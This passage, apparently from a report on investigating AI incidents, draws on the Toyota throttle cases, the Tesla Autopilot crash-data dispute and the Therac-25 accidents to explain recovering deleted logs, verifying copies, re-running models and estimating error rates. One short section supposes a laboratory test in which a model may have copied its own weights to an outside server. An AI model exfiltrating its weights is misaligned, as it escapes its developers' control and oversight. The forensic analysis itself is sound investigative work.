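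Barr's theory did not quite fit these facts, because if Task X stopped running while the car was standing still, the throttle should have stuck almost closed. In May 2013 the claimant's experts found a different bug that they said could fully open the throttle from a standstill. Barr's report on it arrived on 1 August, after the court's deadlines, and the judge refused to admit it (Selna (2013), in *St. John v. Toyota Motor Sales, U.S.A., Inc*). The judge later barred all expert testimony about that bug because the experts could have tested it but had not.

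Toyota asked the judge to dismiss the case. No expert could name the defect that had opened the throttle, and none could rule out that St. John had pressed the wrong pedal. But in October 2013 the judge let a jury hear the claims that the design was defective and that Toyota had failed to warn drivers (Selna, 2013, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*). He dismissed the claims of negligence and of a manufacturing defect.

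Selna reasoned that if the Camry's software had tracked its own failures, a blank record would have helped Toyota. Since it did not track them, the lack of evidence of a failure was "merely inconclusive", which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1. Georgia courts had already allowed circumstantial evidence when a tyre blowout destroyed the part of the tyre that might have been defective, because otherwise a manufacturer would escape liability whenever a defect destroyed the evidence of it. Selna would not make the claimant "trace the untraceable", and he thought circumstantial evidence should also be allowed when software leaves no trace of its errors.

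He then considered whether St. John had pressed the wrong pedal. In the cases Toyota cited, everyone agreed that a part such as an airbag or a brake had failed, and they disputed why. Here the parties disputed whether the car had malfunctioned at all, and St. John's testimony was direct evidence on that question. If jurors believed that she had not pressed the accelerator, they would have found a malfunction and ruled out the main competing cause. This reasoning relies heavily on one witness, and a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal may sincerely believe that it was the brake.

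The judge still did not let Barr tell the jury that the death of Task X had caused this crash, because that theory did not match a car starting from rest. Barr could explain that task death can have unpredictable results.

### The Bookout verdict

Task death was a better explanation for a second crash. In September 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Camry and, by her account, could not slow it down. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Barr told the jury that he could not identify the specific software defect with complete certainty, but that an undetected death of Task X was more likely than not.

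Barr combined his analysis of the code with evidence from the crash. The car should have stopped in a shorter distance if the throttle had been closed. An eyewitness described an alert driver using the brakes. Photographs showed no sign that a floor mat had trapped the pedal, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. On 24 October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. The jurors gave no reasons for their verdict, so nobody knows how much they relied on Barr's theory.

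Barr's code analysis showed that the software fault could happen, and the crash evidence helped show that it did. A hypothetical calculation shows why the case needed both. Suppose the skid marks, the eyewitness account and the other crash evidence are together 40 times as probable if the software failed as if the driver pressed the wrong pedal. A juror who thinks a software failure is almost impossible might start with odds of 1 to 1,000, which the crash evidence would raise to 40 to 1,000, a probability of about 4%. If Barr's analysis persuades the same juror to start at 1 to 19, the crash evidence raises the odds to 40 to 19, or about 68%. Without the crash evidence, the probability would be only 5%, too low to win the case.

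The weak point is the starting odds of a software failure versus a pedal error. Barr showed how the software could fail but not how often it did, and drivers also press the wrong pedal. His criteria for similar incidents did not solve this, because a pedal error that left no trace would also have met them. He counted a crash as similar if the car had much the same software, a witness described unintended acceleration, and nothing suggested a mechanical fault or the wrong pedal.

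### Whether an AI accident can speak for itself

In *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* (2019), the legal scholar Bryan Casey argues that a robot accident can itself be evidence of fault, as the barrel's fall was in *Byrne v Boadle*. This is persuasive for some accidents. If a delivery robot drives into someone standing still on an empty pavement in daylight, a jury doesn't need the robot's log to suspect that something was wrong with the robot or the way its owner ran it.

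Porter distrusted the malfunction doctrine because manufacturers lose control of what they sell. The argument for inferring a defect is stronger for the many AI models that never leave the developer's servers. Their developers are more like warehouse owners than the maker of a 14-year-old car, because they can change or withdraw the models at any time.

The doctrine is harder to apply to language models because they make mistakes even when they work as well as anyone expects. In *Black v. DJO* (2021), the Idaho Supreme Court refused to infer a defect where the injury was a known risk of the product. If a harm sometimes happens with a sound product, the harm alone may be weak evidence that this one was defective.

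How strongly a wrong dose suggests a defect depends on how often sound systems make the same error. Suppose that 2% of the dosing systems on the market have a defect that makes them set one dose in 1,000 wrongly, and that every system sets the same number of doses. Out of 100 million doses, the defective systems set 2 million and get 2,000 wrong. If sound systems make one error in 100,000 doses, they make 980 errors, and about 67% of wrong doses come from defective systems. If sound systems make one error in 10,000, they make 9,800 errors, and the share falls to about 17%. Only the 67% figure meets the "more likely than not" standard, although the defective systems are equally bad in both cases. A developer that publishes a high error rate may therefore find it easier to resist the inference.

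A model also usually picks at random among likely continuations, so the same request can produce a correct dose one day and a wrong one the next with no change in the software. A single error is therefore weak evidence of a defect, and one error-free run of a preserved model would be equally weak evidence that it was sound.

Possible user error also makes the second condition in section 3 harder to meet. A nurse may have typed the patient's weight in pounds instead of kilograms, or the hospital may have written a poor standing instruction. Either could be the sole cause of an overdose, and the log that would show what the model received is missing.

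Courts usually weigh six kinds of circumstantial evidence under the malfunction doctrine. The table compares what Coates could offer with what the patient's family might find without the log.

| Evidence | In *Coates* | In the pump case |
|---|---|---|
| The malfunction itself | Her testimony that the airbags fired without a crash | The pump's own record of the dose it gave |
| Expert evidence on possible causes | Old fault codes that her expert could not explain | Known ways in which the model misreads doses or units |
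| Timing | 14 years after the first sale | Perhaps the day after a model update |
| Similar accidents | None mentioned in the opinion | Overdoses at other hospitals using the same model |
| Elimination of other causes | Good weather and a sober driver, but many earlier repairs | The patient's chart, if it shows that staff entered the correct weight |
| Proof that such accidents don't happen without a manufacturing defect | Ordinary experience of airbags | Hard to find, because sound models also make errors |

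The similar accidents are probably the family's best evidence. Two hospitals can run exactly the same weights, whereas two Explorers of the same age may have had very different owners and repairs. If several hospitals had overdoses within days of an update, and few before it, the normal error rate would no longer explain them well. The family would also need to count the hospitals that had no overdoses, since a model used in thousands of wards will produce a few clusters by chance.

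Manufacturing defects are unlikely in an AI model because its copies are identical. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a badly welded joint in a single car. A damaged or wrongly installed copy of a model would have such a defect, but an error that every copy is equally likely to make comes from the design or the training.

A claimant may therefore do better to name a design defect than to ask for an inference about an unknown one. Under section 2 of the same *Restatement*, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. The hospital's pump could have refused any dose above a fixed limit until a nurse confirmed it. The family could prove that this safeguard was missing without knowing why the model chose the dose. A known error rate would now count against the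 developer, because it shows that the risk was foreseeable. Barr made a similar point about the Camry, whose second chip could have restarted the main one whenever the driver braked and the throttle stayed open, at what he estimated was no added cost per car.

In the *Benavides* case against Tesla, the court held that a jury could find Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, defective because drivers could activate it on roads it was not designed to handle, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The claimants could point to this specific defect, so they did not need to ask the jury to infer an unidentified one.

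Autopilot and the Camry's throttle software came inside cars, which are plainly products. American courts have not settled whether AI software sold by itself is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue over the death of her son, who had used the chatbot app Character.AI. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. European Union law now expressly counts software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some circumstances.

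Even a court that treated the payments agent as a product would probably not let the firm use the malfunction doctrine. American product-liability law covers injuries to people and damage to other property, and generally leaves purely financial losses to contract law. The firm would more likely sue the operator for breach of contract or negligence. Res ipsa loquitur could help with the negligence claim, but only if the firm showed that the operator controlled whatever sent the money, which is hard to show when an employee might have used the agent's login.

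## Copies that survive deletion

A log can exist in several places, so when the operator in the payments case says that the log no longer exists, it may be talking about only one copy, and even that copy may still exist. Both problems arose in a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida. Tesla maintained that it had never received the most important record of the crash, but the record was on its own servers, and the car's computer still held a recoverable copy.

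### The missing Tesla snapshot

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. The crash killed Benavides Leon and severely injured Angulo.

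The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) explains that after a crash, a Tesla normally gathers its data into a package called a snapshot and sends it to the company. Tesla's system unpacks the snapshot and distributes the files across its servers. Engineers can then make an "augmented" video of what the car detected and planned to do.

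McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes. Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt, and the car then "unlinked" its own copy, marking it for deletion. This was standard practice, according to Thadani and Siddiqui's Washington Post report, *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*.

The police didn't get the snapshot. David Riso, the Florida Highway Patrol's investigator, testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to write in a letter instead. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcripts, reports that the letter left out the snapshot. In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer,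 which held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew that testimony after it found evidence that the computer had been running that day.

Benavides Leon's family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. When their lawyers asked for the crash data in 2023, Tesla found video from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It said it had searched its index for two identifiers, one for the car's Autopilot computer and one for the trip, and found neither. It concluded that the car had never sent a snapshot. In May 2024 Tesla told the court that it had no more data.

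That August the plaintiffs obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, objected because starting the computer could trigger a software update and overwrite the data. Specialists instead made an exact, bit-for-bit copy of the memory chip's contents. In October the hacker opened a copy and within minutes found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

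Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' forensic engineer, also recovered the file's name, *snapshot_collision_airbag-deployment.tar*, its checksum (a kind of digital fingerprint) and its exact path on Tesla's server. The plaintiffs could now ask for that specific file. Tesla produced it, along with logs showing that it had been on the server since 6:16 p.m. Pacific time (9:16 p.m. in Florida), two minutes after the crash.

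Electrek dates the server logs to May 2025. The court's order shows that Tesla had admitted by 14 April that it had the snapshot, and that the plaintiffs already had all the evidence they had requested. So the May date is probably wrong, or it refers to further logs.

### A mistake or a cover-up

Tesla called its failure to find the snapshot a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, said the company had been "clumsy". He told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data, because it showed that McGee had time to react.

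The plaintiffs' lawyers thought there were too many failures to be accidental. They could also cite a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team, who testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. That testimony is hard to reconcile with Tesla later producing the file from its servers. Somebody may have deleted only the file's index entry, or only one of several copies.

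Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute three months before the trial. She did not find enough evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay what it had cost the plaintiffs to recover and test the data. Electrek accused Tesla of lying in its headline, which goes further than her ruling. Electrek later wrote that the trial judge had sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations in October 2025, but its earlier report shows that a different judge made that finding in a different lawsuit.

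If Tesla's account is true, its engineers had the file, but the index they searched didn't list it. So "We have no record" may mean only that one search found nothing. An investigator who gets that answer should ask which systems the company searched and what it searched for.

### What the recovered data settled

The augmented video showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, or about 91 feet a second, those detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The video also showed the car planning a path straight through the Tahoe. Moore testified that the car's map marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, and that Autopilot neither switched off nor alerted McGee to take over.

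In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) read the evidence differently, arguing that McGee had received one audible alert and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. One of these was a warning that the car would not brake for him because his foot was on the accelerator. The snapshot could show what the car had detected and when, but the jury still had to decide how much Tesla was to blame.

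In August 2025 the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that the dispute over the data had inflamed the jury and was irrelevant to whether the car was defective. Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

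Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported that on 9 July the attorneys general of those three states asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed its own brief the same day, lists the appeal as pending.

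### What deletion does

A storage device keeps a file's contents separate from the index that records its name and location. Unlinking a file removes its index entry and marks its space as free. The contents stay in this unallocated space until the device erases or overwrites them. The plaintiffs needed a bit-for-bit image because it includes unallocated space, whereas an ordinary copy of a drive includes only the files still in the index.

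Recovery is often partial. If a deleted log filled 1,000 blocks of a drive and newer files have overwritten 300 of them, an examiner may be able to recover the other 700, but the entry about the $400,000 could have been in the overwritten blocks.

A busy server can overwrite a deleted file within minutes, but a computer that is switched off overwrites nothing. McGee's data probably lasted five and a half years mainly because the computer was switched off in a police store. Turning off a running computer, however, erases the text in its working memory. Investigators therefore shouldn't switch a device on or off until a specialist has decided how to copy it.

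The method used on McGee's car won't always work. Many flash drives automatically clear the space that deleted files occupied. If a device encrypts its storage, destroying the key makes everything on it unreadable, including the deleted files. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

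A cloud customer normally can't copy the physical drive, because it belongs to the provider and may hold other customers' data. But the provider may have backups or snapshots (copies of a whole disk at a given moment). These help only if they are stored separately from the original, which PocketOS's recent backups were not.

### Where else to look

An AI agent's work passes through many computers, and the operators of several of them may keep a record for their own purposes. The table lists the main places to look in the payments case.

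| Place | What may survive there | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| An employee's phone or computer | Saved chats, downloaded transcripts, screenshots | What the employee asked the agent to do |
| The employee's browser | History, stored parts of web pages | Whether someone had the agent's page open at 3:12 a.m. |
| The operator | Backups, error reports, copies in monitoring software | The payment order as the model wrote it |
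| The operator's cloud provider | Disk snapshots, access records | Whether the server contacted the model, and which account deleted the log |
| Tools and websites | Database queries, email records, submitted forms | What the agent looked up and what it received |
| The bank | The payment order as it arrived | The account number, amount and time |

None of these fully replaces the log, but together they can narrow down where an error began. Suppose the genuine invoice gives an account number ending in 5127, but the bank received an order for one ending in 5172. If the supplier database returned 5172, the agent passed on an error that was already in the database. If the database returned 5127, the number changed somewhere between the lookup and the bank. A copy of the model's output in the operator's monitoring software could then show whether the model or the payment software swapped the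 digits.

Outside records often show an action without showing who took it, as with Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Differences in time zone can also cause errors. Tesla's server recorded Pacific time and the crash happened on Eastern time, so comparing the clock readings directly would suggest that the data arrived three hours before the crash.

Forensic researchers can find out what a chatbot app leaves on a phone by typing known messages into it on a test phone, then searching an image of the phone's storage for them. They can then delete the chat in the app and search again. The text may be in the app's database, a phone backup or a notification preview. Even if the text is gone, the phone may have recorded when the app was open. The results apply only to the app version the researchers tested, because an update may make the app fetch chats from a server instead of storing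 them on the phone.

A computer's browser history records the address and title of each page visited. Chatbot sites often title a conversation after its subject, so a history entry can show roughly what someone asked about and when, but not the answer. Private browsing removes most of these traces when the user closes the window. Agents that run on the user's own computer can leave much more evidence. Some coding agents save whole sessions there, including each command and its result, and such a file can nearly replace the missing log.

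Physical devices can also disappear. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer not involved in the Benavides case, said that Teslas have a memory card behind the dashboard with data that can go back to the day of purchase. But an insurer that writes off a car may sell it for parts, and the lawyer Mike Nelson has had cases where the parts ended up all over North America. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025), both men in effect advise securing the car and its computer immediately. Koopman added that owners should establish a chain of custody, a record of everyone who has held the evidence.

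### Genuine, edited and forged copies

A copy is useful only if a court can trust that nobody has changed it, which a checksum can help to show. A very simple checksum might add up the digits of an account number, but 5127 and 5172 both add up to 15, so it would miss the swapped digits. A cryptographic checksum runs the whole file through a calculation that gives a completely different result if even one character changes.

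The checksum in the Tesla case came from a method called SHA-1, which turns a file of any size into a number of 160 binary digits. The chance that two unrelated files share the same number is about 1 in 10⁴⁸. Deliberate fraud is a greater worry. In 2017 researchers at Google and CWI, a Dutch institute, made two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 checksum. But they had to construct both files, and forging a match for somebody else's existing file is much harder. Newer methods such as SHA-256 are safer against both accidental matches and fraud.

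Anyone who can edit a file can also calculate a new checksum for it. A match therefore means little unless the original checksum was kept where the forger could not reach it. In the Tesla case, the file was on Tesla's servers and the checksum was on a chip that the Highway Patrol had held for years. If the two match, the file Tesla handed over is the one the car sent. A match doesn't show whether the car's sensors correctly detected what was on the road.

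Most copies of AI conversations have no such protection. Anyone can use a browser's built-in tools to change the words on a web page and then take a screenshot. An exported transcript is usually a plain text file that its owner can edit. A link to a chat on the developer's website is harder to fake, because the text comes from the developer's server. Even a genuine transcript can mislead if it leaves out an earlier message in which the user told the model to play a role.

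The risk of forgery limits how much a copy can prove. Suppose the firm produces a screenshot in which the agent announces the transfer, and the auditors think there is a 5% chance that the firm would have produced it even if the agent had not sent the money. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, however clear the screenshot is. If the odds that the agent sent the money were 1 to 2 beforehand, the screenshot could raise them to at most 20 to 2, a probability of about 91%. Five more screenshots from the same employee would add little, because an employee willing to fake one could also fake the others.

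A record from a company with no stake in the dispute, such as the bank's copy of the order or a database log that the supplier's software made automatically at the time, can be much stronger evidence. Many mail systems also add a cryptographic signature to outgoing emails, which can show that a message came through the sender's system and that nobody has since altered the signed parts. If the invoice with hidden instructions still has a valid signature from an outside company's mail system, the operator can't easily argue that the firm wrote the instructions after the loss.

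### Copies of the weights

Weights can survive in more places than a log if the developer released them, and in far fewer if not. Thousands of people may download released weights, and the developer can't take those copies back. Sites that host such models often publish checksums, so an investigator can confirm that a downloaded copy is the released version. But the model involved in the incident may differ from that version. The operator may have trained it further on its own data, such as invoices, or compressed it by rounding its numbers so that it would run on cheaper machines. Either change gives the file a different checksum and can change what the model does.

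If the developer never released the weights, outsiders rarely have a copy. The developer may still have several, in backups, on the servers of cloud companies that run the model for customers, and among the checkpoints saved during training. A checkpoint from a month before release is a related but different model. The investigator needs the version identifier from the log or a bill to know which copy to ask for, because a general name such as "the latest model" may have referred to different weights in different weeks.

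A preserved set of weights holds no record of the payment, but it proves which model existed and lets investigators run it again.

In the laboratory case, however, a copy of the weights could itself be the evidence. If investigators found a file on the outside server with the same checksum as the laboratory's model, they would know that somebody or something had copied the weights. They would still have to show that the model did it, since an employee with access could have sent the same file. The server's access records might help, for example if the upload began seconds after the model issued a command during the test.

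### Records that only the developer holds

Copies held outside the developer mostly contain a model's inputs and outputs. The model's written reasoning is harder to find, because some developers give customers only a summary of it or return it in an encrypted form that the customer's software can store and send back but can't read. An operator may therefore have the reasoning on its own disks but need the developer's key to read it. Usually only the developer has the scores its safety classifiers gave a conversation and the records of changes it made to the model's hidden instructions.

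Internal test runs leave the fewest outside traces. No customer has a transcript, no bank has a record, and if the test had no internet connection, no website logged a visit. If the laboratory rents its computers, the cloud provider might confirm that a large job ran, but probably not what the model did. An employee might have saved part of the transcript, though the laboratory could challenge it as edited or incomplete. The laboratory may therefore control every full copy of the log, even though its own conduct is in question.

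## Re-running the system to test what it would have done

An investigator who has a model's weights can run the model again in the same situation and see what it does. Even without a log, this can show whether the system was capable of a particular error. But the re-run has to include whatever triggered the error, and experts can easily leave that out, as a hospital in Texas found in 1986.

### The Therac-25

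AECL, a Canadian company, made the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) reports that the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler had used one on more than 500 patients before its first serious accident. On 21 March 1986 an operator there typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to keep the remaining settings. When she turned the beam on, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose far below the one she had requested. Later simulations suggested that the patient, who died five months after the accident, had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads instead of 180.

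AECL sent two engineers, who tested the machine for a day and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested that the patient had received an electric shock instead, but an independent firm found no electrical fault, and the hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and Malfunction 54 appeared again. That patient died within three weeks.

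This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had done. After much effort they made the message appear, and found that it depended on how quickly she edited the settings. Hager had to practise before he could type fast enough to reproduce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained that speed mattered. In Hager's one-paragraph instructions, published in Computing Cases' *How to Produce a Malfunction 54*, the tester has to move down to the bottom of the screen, go "immediately" back up and change the mode.

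Speed mattered because two parts of the software read the operator's entries at different times. One part read the mode and energy, then spent about eight seconds setting the magnets. If the operator changed the mode after that reading, this part did not register the change, but the other part moved the turntable to suit the new mode. The software does not seem to have checked that the magnets and turntable were set for the same mode.

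AECL's first test therefore gave almost no evidence of whether the fault existed. Someone typing slowly would have seen no malfunction either way, so the likelihood ratio of that result was close to 1.

Hager's test had limits too. Clinics that simulated the fault measured very different doses, because the software set different starting pulse rates on different machines. As a result, nobody knows exactly how much radiation each victim received. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, could not attempt a full reconstruction of an earlier injury. The patient had a striped burn that might have matched the slots in the machine's blocking trays, but somebody had thrown the trays away by the time doctors realised the burn was abnormal.

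Frank Borger, a physicist in Chicago, found the same bug in an older machine, the Therac-20. Its fuses and breakers tripped up to three times a week whenever a new class of students used it, because beginners edited the settings in unusual ways. Separate protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug had only been a nuisance. Investigators of an AI incident can check whether other customers of the same model have seen similar signs of the error, since their safeguards may have stopped it before it did harm.

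### What has to match

Hager did not have to read the machine's code, whereas Barr's team later read Toyota's. His method is attractive for AI models because nobody can read their weights the way people read code. But a faithful re-run has to match the original in at least five respects.

| Part of the re-run | What to match in the payments case | What a mismatch could do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The exact version the agent used, with any extra training | A later version may have lost the error or gained it |
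| System prompt | The operator's standing instructions that night | New instructions may require a check on unfamiliar accounts |
| Inputs | The invoice and everything earlier in the session | A short session may hide an error that appears only in long ones |
| Tools | The supplier database as it stood at 3:12 a.m. | A corrected database would return the right number |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the software allowed | A different setting may create errors or hide them |

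These pieces are rarely all in one place. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions come partly from the task, partly from the surrounding software and partly from the model's provider, which makes it hard to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. They were writing about benchmark tests, where researchers set up the task themselves, and someone investigating an accident months later has less information.

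The re-run also needs imitation tools, since using the real banking interface might send another $400,000. These must be built carefully, because if the imitation bank accepts payments that the real one would have rejected, or returns a different error message, the agent may take a path it could not have taken that night.

### Why identical inputs can give different answers

Even a perfect reconstruction may not give the same answer twice, because the software chooses randomly among likely continuations. If the model gives the correct digit of an account number a 97% chance and a wrong digit 3%, about 3 runs in 100 will contain the wrong digit. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the software favours the likeliest continuation. At zero it always takes the likeliest, which should make every run the same.

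In practice the runs can still differ, because computers round the results of their sums, so the order of the additions can change the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4 and rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

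The order in which a chip adds numbers depends on how many requests the server is handling, because servers save time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a row of four numbers. A chip that receives the row alone splits the work and calculates (a + b) + (c + d), but if other rows arrive with it, the chip adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two totals can differ in the last digit, which is usually harmless. But if two possible next words are almost equally likely, the difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

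In a September 2025 post on *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He attributed the differences between runs mainly to the fact that "the load (and thus batch-size) nondeterministically varies" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Rounding had long been the usual explanation, but rounding alone would give the same error every time. The payments agent's request at 3:12 a.m. may have reached a quiet server, while a re-run at noon would share a batch with many other requests.

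Horace He's team fixed the order of the additions for every batch size and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). This added an overhead of about 61.5%, which the developers of SGLang, a program for running models, later reduced to about 34%. Other customers' requests can also slow down. *LLM-42* (2026) found that adding a single request for repeatable output to a batch cut the throughput of the whole batch by 56%. In January, the paper described the technique as largely confined to debugging and verification.

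That has begun to change. *Vosti* (2026), which uses formal proofs to check that an implementation is repeatable, reported in September that SGLang, its rival vLLM and the Chinese developer DeepSeek had brought related modes into production systems. There are also faster methods. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone, then pad every later batch to a fixed size so that the chip always divides the work in the same way. In one of their tests, a step took 19.4 milliseconds on an ordinary server, 88.4 with the order of additions fixed, and 32.6 with their method. *BlockLock* (2026) also keeps the batch size fixed, and does not promise the same output if the size changes.

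These guarantees are narrow. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee holds only with the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of the model among chips. An investigator who runs the right weights on different chips cannot rely on it.

If the operator had been using repeatable inference on the night of the payment, and the exact input, settings and random seed survived, investigators could regenerate the lost output. They could check a suspicious transcript the same way, by entering its prompts and comparing the replies. But turning on repeatable inference afterwards only makes the new runs agree with each other. This could mislead investigators, because 400 runs with the same seed would only repeat one result 400 times. To learn how often the agent makes an error, they need to let the random choices vary.

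### Checking that it is still the same model

An investigator without the weights has to send prompts to the developer's service, or to another company that runs the model, and trust that the model has not changed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists ways a provider might serve something other than the advertised model, on purpose or by accident. The provider might use a smaller version, a compressed one, one with further training or a different model.

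Model Equality Testing, a 2024 method, checks whether a service is running the same model as a trusted copy. The tester sends the same prompts to both and measures how closely their answers match, position by position. If the service's answers differ from the trusted copy's by more than the copy's answers differ from each other, the service is probably running something else. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one answer from the service for each prompt, which it scores and ranks among many from the trusted copy. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land at any rank.

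Both approaches are harder to apply because honest companies run the same model differently. They choose their own temperatures, discourage repetition and add default instructions, often without telling customers. Counting every such difference as a swap will lead to false accusations, but a test that allows for all of them may miss real swaps.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish model substitution from honest differences in settings. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Differences in settings tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts the temperature to cancel that shift. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. The researchers tested it on 26 apparently honest services and on simulated services that sent 10% of requests to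 a substitute model. With 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and settings.

In the comparison tests, the 2024 and 2025 methods caught none of the 10% swaps. The company had adapted the methods and set them to tolerate the same honest differences, so these results are weak evidence of how well they perform the tasks they were designed for.

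The weakest result for *API-TAIL* came from a situation close to the one an investigator would face. The substitute was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B in place of Qwen3.8-27B, running on its developer's own platform. With ordinary user settings, the test never detected the substitute when it answered 10% of requests, even with 400 requests, and detected it only 7% of the time when it answered 25%. A model update normally changes every answer, which should be easier to detect, but the experiments did not cover that case.

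The method also requires the weights of the advertised model, which outsiders do not have for closed models such as Claude. Comparing texts directly requires only samples from before the loss and from today. If the firm had saved several hundred of the agent's answers before the loss, it could send the same prompts again and compare the new answers with the old ones. A close match would suggest that the service still runs the same model in much the same way, but it would not prove which model handled the request at 3:12 a.m. If the provider sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, that request might have been one of them, and a single answer is not enough to detect the switch.

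### Twelve errors in 400 runs

Suppose the developer of the payments agent's model still has the weights and lets the auditors use them. The auditors reconstruct the prompt from the operator's instructions, the invoice and the supplier database. Before running the agent, they define the error as an order to pay the account that received the $400,000, so a run that pays a different wrong account does not count. The agent makes the error in 12 of 400 runs, a reproduction rate of 3%. A comparison model with the same prompt and tools makes it in none of 400 runs.

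AI Investigations advises treating such findings as "rates, not facts", and a rate from 400 runs is only an estimate. Twelve errors are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1.7% to 5.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Nor do zero errors show that the comparison model never makes the mistake. If its true rate is *p*, the chance of 400 runs without an error is (1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰. The highest rate that still leaves a 5% chance of such a clean result is the solution of:

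(1 − *p*)⁴⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 400 = 0.75%

This shortcut is the rule of three. After *n* runs without an error, the true rate is probably no more than 3 ÷ *n*.

The difference between the models is unlikely to be luck. If both made the error at the same rate, each of the 12 errors would have been equally likely to fall in either set of runs, and the chance of all 12 falling in the agent's set would be roughly 1 in 4,000. So something about the agent's model makes it prone to this error, and the prompt alone doesn't cause it in every model.

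The auditors now know that the agent could have sent the payment, but not that it did. The re-run measures how the model tends to behave, which doesn't depend on who sent the money that night. They would have counted the same 12 errors if a thief had sent it using the agent's login.

The re-run still helps because it replaces a guess. The auditors originally put the odds at 1 to 2 that the agent, not a person, sent the payment. Suppose they had reasoned that the agent would make this error in 1 session in 1,000, and that a person would send such a payment on 2 nights in 1,000. The re-run changes the first figure to 30 in 1,000, so the starting odds become 30 to 2, a probability of about 94%. The second figure is still a guess, and no experiment on the model can improve it. If the police found that an employee's cousin owned the receiving account, the auditors would have to raise that figure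 greatly, and the agent's 3% error rate would matter much less.

#### Why a low rate does not clear the system

The payment has already gone wrong, so the question is which of several unlikely things happened. The operator might reply that the agent got the payment right in 97% of the runs. That would be a good reason to doubt that the agent will fail tomorrow, but it doesn't rule out the agent as the cause of this failure.

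Even 400 runs without an error would prove little. A model that makes the error once in 1,000 sessions has about a 67% chance of getting through 400 runs without it. If the comparison model's true rate is 1 in 100,000, that chance is more than 99%, yet the model would still make about 100 errors in 10 million payments. Each of the 100 customers affected could pay for 400 re-runs and see nothing wrong. To bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 1 in 100,000, the auditors would need 300,000 runs without an error.

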